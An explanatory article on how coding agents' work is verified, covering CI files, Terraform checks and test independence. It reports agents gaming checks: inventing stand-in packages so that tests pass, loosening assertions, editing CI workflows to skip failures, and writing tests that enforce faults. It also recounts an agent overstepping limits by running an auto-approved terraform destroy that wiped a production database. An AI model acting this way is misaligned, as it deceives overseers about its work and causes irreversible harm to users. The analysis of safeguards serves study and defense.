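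These rates come from setups that were impossible to complete, so we can't use them to estimate how many ordinary environments contain invented packages. The study also used only a handful of artificial projects and mostly one model. Still, the behavior was consistent enough to show that a pass alone doesn't prove the agent obtained the real dependency.

Matter found a way to prevent fabrication in these projects. A simple agent built for the study cheated in all 16 runs without countermeasures, with both Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. It never cheated when the prompt banned replacements, the agent had a tool for reporting the problem, and the run ended once it filed a report. The reporting tool alone had no effect. The same combination failed in Repo2Run, where 13 of 16 runs still passed even after Matter turned every action into a formal tool call. It worked only when Matter also replaced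 Repo2Run's prompt and removed a reminder after every step to get the tests to pass. The new prompt was both shorter and less insistent on passing, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### Invented packages and legitimate mocks

Suppose the shop takes card payments through a private package called `cardpay`. The setup agent can't download it, so it reads how the shop uses the package and writes this:

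```python
# cardpay/__init__.py, written by the setup agent
def charge(amount):
    return "approved"
```

The checkout test now passes, but the real function might expect an amount in cents while the shop sends dollars. A customer who owes $45 would then pay 45 cents, and the test would still pass because the invented function approves anything. The pass shows only that the shop's code matches the agent's guess about the payment package. Monperrus's array code had a similar weakness, since its two halves used the same wrong formula.

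Programmers replace parts of a system in tests all the time. A mock is a stand-in that a team has chosen for a particular test, often because the real service is slow or charges money:

```python
def test_checkout_places_order(monkeypatch):
    # No real payment here. The nightly tests use the provider's trial account.
    monkeypatch.setattr(cardpay, "charge", lambda amount: "approved")
    assert checkout(order_total=40) == "order placed"
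```

This mock returns the same word as the invented package and would miss the same mistake with cents. But anyone who reads the test can see that it doesn't cover payment, and the team has arranged to test payment elsewhere. The real package also has to be installed, because the test replaces only one of its functions. With the invented package, the test file looks as if it uses the real one, and the nightly tests would also call the fake if they ran in the same environment.

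An agent may reasonably propose a mock when a service is unavailable, provided it says so and the team accepts the gap. Some teams put much more work into their stand-ins. StrongDM, for example, built working clones of the outside services its software uses.

### Agents that edit the CI file

In continuous integration, a file in the project tells the server how to set up the environment and which tests to run. On GitHub, such a file is called a workflow. A simple one for the shop could look like this:

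```yaml
on: pull_request
jobs:
  tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
      - run: pytest tests
```

For every pull request, the server fetches the code, installs the packages and runs everything in the `tests` folder. The project's settings can require the check named "tests" to succeed before anyone merges the change. But the workflow file determines what that check does, and a small edit can alter it:

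| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Change `pytest tests` to `pytest tests/unit` | The server runs only the unit tests |
| Change it to `pytest tests -k "not fifty"` | The server leaves out every test with "fifty" in its name |
| Add `continue-on-error: true` to the last step | All the tests run, but a failure no longer fails the check |

After any of these edits, the pull request can show that all checks passed while the shop still charges $5 on a $50 order. The test files are unchanged, so a reviewer who looks only for deleted tests or weaker assertions will miss the edit. Each edit can also have a legitimate purpose, such as moving slow browser tests to a nightly run or stopping an unreliable test from blocking everyone's work.

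Agents don't often edit continuous integration (CI) configuration files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents. Roughly 7% changed a CI file, and CI files made up about 1.1% of the files the agents changed. Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI files, compared with 71.8% of the others.

In an evaluation by Ghaleb and Rathnayake, cited in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), models writing workflow files from descriptions sometimes left out steps or misread the requirements.

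Ghaleb also found that automated runs succeeded at almost the same rate for pull requests that changed GitHub workflows (75.6%) as for the rest (74.9%), and concludes that agents handle these changes reliably. These rates show that the edited workflows usually run without an error, but not that the edits were right, because removing a failing test from a workflow would also raise its success rate.

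When agents change a program and its infrastructure files in the same pull request, the change is often merged without outside review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, in two collections. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests made such mixed changes, and more than 70% of those involved CI. In samples matched for size and type of project, 43% of the agents' mixed changes in one collection and 56% in the other were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author. Half of these unreviewed changes were merged within about 30 minutes. Of the mixed changes submitted by people, 19% had no outside review, although that sample contained only 79 pull requests.

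Developers who ran agents may have carefully checked some of the unreviewed changes before submitting them, and GitHub would have no record of it. But Soualhi and Suleiman also looked at contributors who lack permission to change the project directly and need somebody else to accept their work. Across all kinds of changes, 64% of these contributors' agent-written pull requests were reviewed, compared with 83% of their human-written ones.

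Soualhi and Suleiman call the underlying problem circular verification. They argue that if a pull request changes the workflow that checks it, a passing result provides no independent assurance. That is too strong for an edit that only adds a new test and leaves the existing ones in place, but the passing result doesn't show which kind of edit was made, so a reader has to check the workflow file. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects require a person other than the author to approve any change to these files, and turn off automatic merging for such changes.

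## How agents write infrastructure code and how it is checked

An agent that weakens a CI file can hide a fault in the shop's program, but a mistake in infrastructure code can do damage directly, because a tool uses that code to set up running servers, networks and databases.

### Terraform's cycle

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for a database of orders that only the company's network may reach. The agent writes a Terraform configuration, which describes the desired result and leaves the necessary steps to the tool:

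```hcl
resource "aws_security_group" "orders" {
  vpc_id = var.company_network
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["10.0.0.0/16"]
  }
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier             = "orders"
  engine                 = "postgres"
  instance_class         = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage      = 20
  username               = "shop"
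  password               = var.db_password
  db_subnet_group_name   = "private"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.orders.id]
  publicly_accessible    = false
}
```

The first block is a firewall rule that admits only computers whose addresses begin with 10.0, which in this example are the company's own. The second block describes the database and puts it in a part of the network with no route to the internet. The last line makes AWS, Amazon's cloud service, give the database only a private address.

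HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* divides the rest of the work into three steps: initialize, plan and apply. Initializing prepares the folder and installs the provider, a plugin that translates the configuration into requests to a particular cloud.

Planning is a preview. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current condition of the resources it already manages, compares them with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match. For the new database, the end of the plan reads:

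```text
Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Applying carries out the changes, and Terraform then records which real database belongs to the entry called `orders`. This record is called the state, and by default Terraform keeps it in a file on the computer that ran the command, according to HashiCorp's *State*. Terraform uses both the state and the configuration to plan changes. If someone deletes the database's entry from the configuration, Terraform still finds the database in the state and plans to destroy it. Losing the state file leaves Terraform with no record of the database, so it plans to create another one.

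By default, `terraform apply` shows the plan and waits for a person to approve it, but an agent can skip this approval with `-auto-approve`. The cloud may change between the preview and the run, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. A team can also save a plan to a file and apply that file.

### The ladder of checks

A configuration can pass through six checks, each with its own oracle:

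| Check | What decides the result | Who supplies it | An error it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Terraform's grammar | HashiCorp | A missing bracket |
| Provider schema | The provider's list of resources, settings and value types | The provider's developers | `public_access = false`, a setting that does not exist |
| Plan | A comparison with the state and the existing resources, and a reader's judgment of the proposed changes | Terraform and the reader | A change that would delete a database still in use |
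| Real deployment | The cloud's response to each request | AWS | A server image that AWS has withdrawn |
| Stated intent | The sentence "only the company's network may reach it" | The shop's owner | A firewall rule that admits a partner company |
| Security policy | Rules for all of the company's systems | The security team | Any database with a public address |

The `terraform validate` command covers the first two rows. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes it as checking syntax, setting names and value types without accessing the cloud or the stored state. The check is fast and harmless, but it misses many problems. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had language models write templates for CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed when the team deployed them.

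The lower checks are partly independent of the agent. In the free-delivery example, the agent supplied both the function and the expected fee, so one misreading could make both wrong. With infrastructure code, an agent that uses a nonexistent setting called `public_access` gets an error message, whatever tests it has written. AWS also rejects an invalid request whether a person or an agent wrote it.

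But AWS can only check whether a request is possible, not whether the shop's owner wanted it. In Barr and colleagues' terms, it is a nearly complete but unsound oracle, because it accepts almost every correct configuration but also many wrong ones. It occasionally refuses a correct configuration for reasons such as a full data center.

### A configuration that deploys and exposes the database

Three changed lines are enough to open the database to the internet:

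```hcl
# in the firewall rule: admit every address
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]

# in the database: a part of the network with a route to the internet
  db_subnet_group_name = "public"
  publicly_accessible  = true
```

The syntax is valid, and all the settings exist. The plan again lists two resources to add and none to destroy. AWS creates both without an error, and the shop's program connects and stores its orders. But anyone on the internet can now reach the database's login and try passwords.

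An agent could arrive at this configuration by imitating public examples. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances* makes its database publicly accessible "for simplicity". It warns readers not to do this in production, but someone who copies only the code leaves out the warning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some errors in their experiment came from patterns common in public templates.

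The agent could also arrive at the three changes by trial and error. Suppose it tests its work by connecting to the new database from a CI server outside the company's network. The connection times out with the correct configuration but succeeds once the three changes are made. An agent that edits until its checks pass would then replace the correct configuration with the wrong one, and the successful connection would look like proof that it had fixed something.

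### The agent's test and the security team's policy

Terraform has its own test language. HashiCorp's *Tests* presents it as a way to make sure that later updates don't break a configuration. By default, a test creates real, short-lived resources and then compares their settings with expected values. It can also stop after the plan. An agent that has just opened the database might write this:

```hcl
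run "database_accepts_connections" {
  command = plan
  assert {
    condition     = aws_db_instance.orders.publicly_accessible == true
    error_message = "The database must be publicly accessible"
  }
}
```

The test passes because it restates a line of the configuration. It is also fault-enforcing, because it will fail when a colleague corrects the fault by closing the database. Even a test that expected the right value, `false`, would mostly confirm that the agent had written the same word in two files, although it would catch a later change.

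Tests like this can also skip the independent check of whether AWS accepts the request. This happens when they use a mock provider, which simulates the cloud's behavior without creating anything. HashiCorp's *terraform-test*, a set of instructions for agents that write such tests, covers mock providers.

A security team's policy comes from people who haven't seen the agent's code. Many teams write policies in Rego, the language of a free tool called Open Policy Agent, and run them on the plan:

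```rego
package company.databases

import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  r.change.after.publicly_accessible
  msg := sprintf("%s has a public address", [r.address])
}
```

The policy checks every change in the plan and rejects any database with a public address. It doesn't mention the shop or the orders database, and it may have been written years before either existed, so a misreading of the owner's request can't affect it.

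Teams can use existing rules to check infrastructure code. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon RDS* lists rules for databases, including one against public access. Datadog's *rds db instance publicly accessible* applies the same rule to the Terraform file and rates a violation as critical. Checking the file or the plan can stop the mistake before deployment, whereas AWS's *rds-instance-public-access-check*, in its usual mode, examines databases after a change, when an exposed one may already be online.

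A policy can be independent of the agent and still miss the owner's requirement. Suppose a partner company connects privately to the shop's network from addresses beginning with 10.20. If the agent writes `10.0.0.0/8` in the firewall rule instead of `10.0.0.0/16`, the partner can reach the orders database. The database has no public address, so the policy accepts it. Turbot's *RDS DB Instances should prohibit public access* notes that its version of the policy checks neither the firewall nor the network's routes. To catch this mistake, somebody has to write a separate check for the owner's requirement.

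### What the benchmarks measured

Language models were initially poor at writing infrastructure code. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the Terraform exercises in IaC-Eval on its first attempt, compared with 86.6% of a set of ordinary Python exercises.

Three later experiments stop at different points on the ladder. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, covers deployment, intent and security. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on editing existing projects rather than writing new ones. The projects use the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which generates a CloudFormation template from infrastructure described in Python. The tests examine the template without deploying it. For *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated 186 of IaC-Eval's tasks and recorded whether each answer failed at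 validation, at the plan or at a Rego policy.

| Experiment | Task | Standard for success | First attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIaC-Eval, Zhang and colleagues | 153 CloudFormation templates | AWS deploys it | 20.8% to 30.2%, six models | 55.2% to 95.5% within 15 attempts |
| SWE-InfraBench, Tarasova and colleagues | 100 edits to CDK projects | All tests of the template pass | 34%, the best of 20 models | 65%, the best after a second attempt |
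| Jouini | 186 Terraform configurations | Validation, plan and policy all pass | 62.4%, GPT-5.4 | 84.4%, GPT-4o with documentation and up to three retries |

The newest model in the table is GPT-5.4, so agents of late 2026 probably do better on the first attempt. The standards also differ too much for a ranking. The pattern of where the answers fail, however, carries over to newer models.

In DPIaC-Eval, templates deployed successfully much more often than they did what the user wanted. DPIaC-Eval gave six models from 2024 and 2025 descriptions in English and deployed their templates in an otherwise empty AWS account. When a template failed, the model saw the error message and tried again. Adding a cloud engineer's hints raised the deployment rate above 90% for every model and to 98% for the two Claude models, although the engineer could consult the correct templates when writing the hints.

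For 51 of the tasks, a cloud expert then listed the resources and settings that the template had to contain. On average, 58.8% of the models' final templates had all the resources and 40.5% had all the settings, but only 25.2% had both. Zhang and colleagues also ran Checkov, a free program that checks infrastructure code against security rules. The templates satisfied 75.3% of the rules on average, but only 8.4% of the templates subject to any rule satisfied them all.

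A template fails if it breaks a single rule, and some security rules don't suit every system, so that last figure doesn't mean that nine out of ten templates were dangerous. AWS's list, for example, requires each database to be spread over several data centers, which a database for a weekend experiment may not need. But checks against the expert's list and with Checkov both found problems in templates that AWS had accepted, and more attempts at deployment would not have revealed them.

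SWE-InfraBench shows how feedback can inflate a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 34% of the edits on its first attempt. A second attempt raised this to 44% when the model saw a short error message and the number of failed tests, and to 64% when it saw the full test output. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the full output often contains the exact value a test expects, so the model can copy it without understanding the problem. Detailed messages also help a model fix the actual problem, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A real project has no finished template from which to take the expected values.

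A language model, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, hid part of a working project and drafted the instruction and the tests. Other models criticized the draft, and engineers reviewed it. The hidden original code also had to pass the tests. Because people had written that code for a real purpose, this checked the tests against something other than the model's own reading of the task. Passing couldn't show that the tests were strict enough, so the reviewers had to judge that.

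Jouini's results show that as models improve, a larger share of their failures occurs at the policy check, which comes after validation. Without retries or documentation, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed 160 tasks, 9 of them (6%) at the policy check. GPT-4o failed 109, with 18 (17%) at the policy check, and GPT-5.4 failed 70, with 28 (40%) there. Retries had a similar effect. When GPT-4o could only look up documentation, it had 27 validation failures and 9 policy failures. When it could also retry, it had 8 and 14. Policy failures rose because more configurations reached the policy check. The earlier checks are therefore less informative for a stronger agent, since nearly everything it writes passes them.

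The policies in this benchmark, however, specify what each task was supposed to produce, so those 14 policy failures were not security faults. Eleven of the 14 configurations broke rules that the task description never mentioned, such as a requirement to label a storage bucket "example", and GPT-4o satisfied these rules once it could read them. Jouini traced the other three failures to mistakes in the benchmark's policies. A policy written independently of the agent can therefore reject correct work, so somebody has to check the policies too.

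### Turning error messages into edits

An error message may identify a mistake without showing how to fix it. Jouini found that Qwen kept using settings that didn't exist because the error message indicated only that Terraform did not expect them. After repeated attempts, nonexistent settings still accounted for 27 of the 69 remaining failures.

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a more structured loop called MACOG. One agent, the Architect, turns the request into a list of resources, connections and requirements. Another adds the settings the cloud needs, and a third writes the Terraform code, using only words that the grammar and the provider's schema allow. A program then translates the code back into a list and compares it with the earlier list.

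The code then goes through outside checks: validation, security policies, a cost estimate, and a trial plan and deployment in an isolated environment. Each failed check returns structured data, such as the name of a missing field, and a fixed procedure maps it to a small edit. The edit changes the code if a field is missing, or the list if a database is in the wrong region. Small edits help because a model that rewrites the whole file may break parts that already worked.

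To decide what to repair next, MACOG computes a score for the code *T* under the user's constraints *C*:

*J*(*T*, *C*) = λ₁(1 − *v*<sub>schema</sub>) + λ₂(1 − *v*<sub>policy</sub>) + λ₃ max(0, *v*<sub>cost</sub> − *B*) + λ₄(1 − *v*<sub>deploy</sub>)

The schema, policy and deployment values are each 1 if the corresponding check passes and 0 if it fails. *v*<sub>cost</sub> is the estimated cost, *B* is the budget, and the λs are weights. The loop ends when *J* reaches zero or the attempts run out.

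Khan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 12.53 out of 100 on IaC-Eval when given only a few examples, 35.83 when also given error messages as ordinary text, and 74.02 with MACOG. MACOG's score falls to 56.93 without the trial deployment, the largest drop from removing any single part, and to 61.45 without the security checker. These figures need confirmation because Khan and colleagues call the MACOG scores "placeholder values" in the caption of the main results table but discuss them as results in the text.

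The formula has no term for the owner's request. If the Architect takes "the company's network" to include the partner's network, every later agent works from that interpretation. Comparing the two lists confirms only that the code matches it, so *J* can reach zero even though the partner has access to the orders.

### Changes that can't be undone

None of these benchmarks measured the most damaging kind of mistake, which is destroying valuable resources. The models wrote code for empty accounts or isolated environments, or nobody deployed the code, so there were no such resources at risk.

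When a program's code is wrong, a team can usually return to the previous version, but doing the same with Terraform files doesn't restore deleted data. The files describe the orders database but don't contain the orders, so Terraform can only recreate a deleted database empty. Canary releases like Atlassian's don't help here, because a team can't try out a deletion on a small part of a database.

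An edit that looks harmless can delete a database. Some AWS database settings, including storage encryption, can't be changed after the database is created. If an agent turns on encryption for an existing database to satisfy a security rule, Terraform plans to delete the database and create a new one. Whether a copy of the data survives depends on other settings. The code in HashiCorp's tutorial, for example, turns off the final backup that AWS would otherwise take.

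In alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes using Claude Code on the evening of 26 February 2026 to add a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, so the agent started deleting them one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state with one that described the real course platform. The agent then chose `terraform destroy` as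 a cleaner way to remove the duplicates.

That command deletes everything in the state. It removed the platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups disappeared too. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The recovery was partly luck, because AWS says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

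Reviewing the plan would have caught the mistake. The syntax and settings were valid, and AWS carried out the deletions as requested, so the other technical checks had no error to detect. But `terraform destroy` normally lists every resource it will delete and asks for approval first, and the course database would have been on that list. Grigorev had caught the earlier mistake that evening by reading such a list, but this time the command ran with automatic approval. As Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Grigorev concluded that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks.

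Software can apply the same check to a saved plan. This addition to the earlier policy rejects any plan that deletes or replaces a database:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

The rule works only if the agent can't skip it by running Terraform directly. Deletion protection is harder to skip because AWS itself blocks any attempt to delete the database. AWS includes this setting in its list of security rules, so a routine policy check could have flagged that it was missing long before that evening.

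Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A program now restores the latest backup every night and runs a query on it to confirm that it works. But anyone with sufficient permissions can switch off deletion protection with another command, and an agent may have those permissions. Grigorev therefore no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and reads every plan before running it by hand.

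## What makes a check independent

The security team's policy caught the exposed orders database, but the agent's own test did not. One could conclude that tests are worth little when the builder writes them. Sion and April (2026) make this case for coding agents in general in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, warning that code and tests based on the same reading of a specification can agree with each other and still be "jointly wrong".

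### The argument against self-written tests

The argument has four premises, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. A pass is evidence only so far as the test would have failed on wrong code | A suite that passes right and wrong code equally often, yet whose passes still make right code more likely |
| 2. Code and tests from one source tend to share a misreading | Agents whose tests state the requirement correctly just as often when their code is wrong as when it is right |
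| 3. Self-written tests therefore pass wrong code more often than separately made tests do | Self-written and separately made suites that detect equal shares of the same builder's faults |
| 4. Changing the source would restore the evidence | Tests from a new source that detect other faults well but still pass most of this builder's wrong code |

The premise about how much evidence a pass provides follows from the rules of probability, so no experiment could disprove it. The other three premises are claims about how agents and people make mistakes.

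An agent might repeat every misreading in its tests, but misreadings might account for only a few of its faults. If the agent knows that a $50 order ships free but types the wrong variable name in the code, its test will check for a fee of zero and fail. Monperrus's agent caught 18 defects in its operating system with tests it had written itself. Whether shared misreadings make an agent's own tests weaker therefore depends on what proportion of its faults are misreadings rather than slips like the wrong variable name. A fair comparison also has to allow for effort, since separately made tests could do better simply because there are more of them.

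Taking a check from a different source helps only if that source doesn't repeat the builder's mistake. A second agent or a person may misread a badly worded requirement the same way the builder did.

Sion and April also describe how a builder can implement the whole specification correctly and still test only the behaviour it had in mind. If it tested a correct delivery function only with orders of $20 and $80, a colleague could later break the $50 threshold and the suite would still pass. A separate tester would catch this only if it thought to test a $50 order, which depends more on imagination than on independence. In Sion and April's experiment, however, a verifier in a fresh context (a new session without the builder's conversation, code or tests) detected more planted faults than the builder's tests did.

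### What a pass is worth

Let *q* be the chance that the code is wrong before anyone runs the tests. Let *b* be the chance that the suite passes wrong code, and *a* the chance that it passes right code. Wrong code that passes then makes up a share *qb* of all cases, and right code that passes makes up (1 − *q*)*a*. The chance that the code is wrong after a pass is the wrong share divided by the total:

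P(wrong | pass) = *qb* / (*qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*)

Take 100 changes to the shop's program, of which 20 are wrong, so *q* is 0.2. Assume that the suite never rejects right code, so *a* is 1:

| *b* | Wrong changes that pass | Right changes that pass | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 80 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

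If *b* is 0.1, a pass cuts the risk from 20% to about 2%. If *b* is 0.9, the risk is still about 18%, so the team has learned almost nothing from running the tests. CI shows the same passing result in both cases, so the team can't work out *b* from the number of tests or the fact that they pass.

A better builder also lowers the risk. If only 2% of changes are wrong, the risk is 1.8% even with the suite that passes 90% of wrong code. A team whose agent delivers few faults may therefore know little about how good its tests are, since its record would look much the same with weak ones.

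The risk also depends on *a*. If a suite passes right and wrong code equally often, *a* and *b* cancel out and the risk stays at *q*. If it passes wrong code more often than right code, a pass raises the risk above *q*. The agent's test of the $50 order is an extreme case. It requires the faulty result, so only a wrong function can pass it.

Agents complicate the calculation because they rarely run a suite just once. After a failure, the builder may correct the code, which lowers *q*, or loosen an assertion, as some of Lee's agents did, which raises *b*. Either way the session ends with a pass, so *a* and *b* have to describe the whole process of testing and repair, not just the final run.

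### Separate organisations and separate failures

Engineers of safety-critical systems were separating builders from checkers long before there were coding agents. The engineering association IEEE (2005) defined three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, on verifying and validating software. NASA lists the same three in its software handbook. The association has revised the standard several times, and IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August 2025. Sion and April adapt the three kinds to agents, replacing financial independence with independence of incentives:

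| Kind | What IEEE asked for in 2004 | Sion and April's counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Checkers who did not help develop the software and who form their own understanding of the problem | The verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use a different model |
| Managerial | A separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when | The program that runs the builder doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier |
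| Financial | A budget that the developers don't control | The verifier's objective doesn't depend on the builder's success |

In 2004, IEEE also described five common arrangements. The strictest has all three kinds of independence, and regulations generally require it where a failure could kill people. In the loosest, called embedded, checkers work alongside the developers but should not be directly involved in writing the software, so an agent that tests its own code is less independent than even this arrangement allows.

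Anyone can establish these facts about an organisation by asking who did the work and who paid for it. Statistical independence is a different property. Two failures are statistically independent if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. If the builder gets 20% of changes wrong and an independent verifier misses 10% of faults, 2% of all changes are wrong and get through.

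Organisational independence is useful partly because it should make failures more independent. IEEE warned in the 2004 edition that checkers from the developers' own company might miss errors by using the "same assumptions" that hid them from the developers. But separate organisations can share assumptions too. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two companies could be independent in all three of IEEE's senses and still license the same language model. Separation also doesn't help with a requirement that most readers find confusing.

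An annex to the 2004 edition suggests checking software against a separately made prototype. The annex says both could contain similar errors, but that this is unlikely when they come from independent sources. An experiment two decades earlier had given reason to doubt that claim.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Some engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on one input in a million.

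Some proponents went further and suggested testing two versions against each other. A computer would run both on many inputs and accept every output on which they agreed, so people wouldn't have to work out the correct answers. A test with an expected value makes the same comparison for one input, because the expected value is a second answer, supplied by whoever wrote the test. Evidence about separately written programs is therefore also relevant to separately written tests.

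Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two universities the same specification and obtained 27 programs, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

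Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and they answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

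Knight and Leveson ran every program that passed on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But when they did fail, they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
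|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often this would happen if the programs failed independently. Their figures imply about 126 inputs, a tenth of what they observed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so they rejected independence.

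About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied from their neighbours. Inexperience alone does not explain the shared faults either, because the participant with the most experience of this type of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of them. The participants gave surprisingly similar answers when asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem were hardest.

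One common fault was in recognizing three points on a straight line. The angle such points form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of the two cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Another fault was comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Four students made this mistake, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs. It made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so programs that share a mistake do not always fail together.

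Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents and again found more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

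Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the experiment's 27 programs were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs, so the average is no guarantee for any particular group. For someone choosing a verifier, this means separate authorship can help a great deal, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

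### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the programs' failures would coincide even if the programmers had never influenced each other and had no teachers in common, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

They give each input *x* a number θ(*x*), the chance that a program fails on *x* if someone picks it at random from all the programs that programmers might write. Now let two programmers work in complete isolation. On a given input, the chance that both of their programs fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². To find the chance of a joint failure in ordinary use, average this over the inputs that users actually supply. With E standing for that average:

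P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be (E[θ])², the average failure rate squared. Variance can't be negative, so joint failures are on average at least this common. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

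For example, suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of them and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs (1% × 1%). But there is a 1% chance that both fail on any given hard input (10% × 10%), so they both fail on 0.1% of all inputs, ten times the rate under independence, even if neither programmer knew anything about the other's work.

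Before running either program, we expect the second to fail 1% of the time. If the first fails, we know that the input was hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises to 10%.

Programs that rarely fail don't necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee compare programs to coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and two coins both land tails 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected if they were independent. Reliable programs can be much further from independence, because their few failures tend to occur on the same small set of inputs.

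The model describes averages over programs that might have been written, so any two actual programs may fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody can estimate θ for a new project without commissioning many versions of the same program. The formula therefore doesn't supply a number for a risk assessment, but it does show that having programmers work separately isn't enough to justify multiplying their programs' failure rates.

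### What a different method can change

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, with the same inputs hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, the result becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

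The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative when one tends to be strong where the other is weak. Changing the method can therefore reduce joint failures even if the new method is no more reliable than the old one. In the earlier example, let each method have its own hard tenth of the inputs, with a failure chance of 0.1 there and none elsewhere:

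| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 10 times |
| Half | 0.0005 | 5 times |
| A tenth | 0.0001 | Equal |
| None | 0 | Better |

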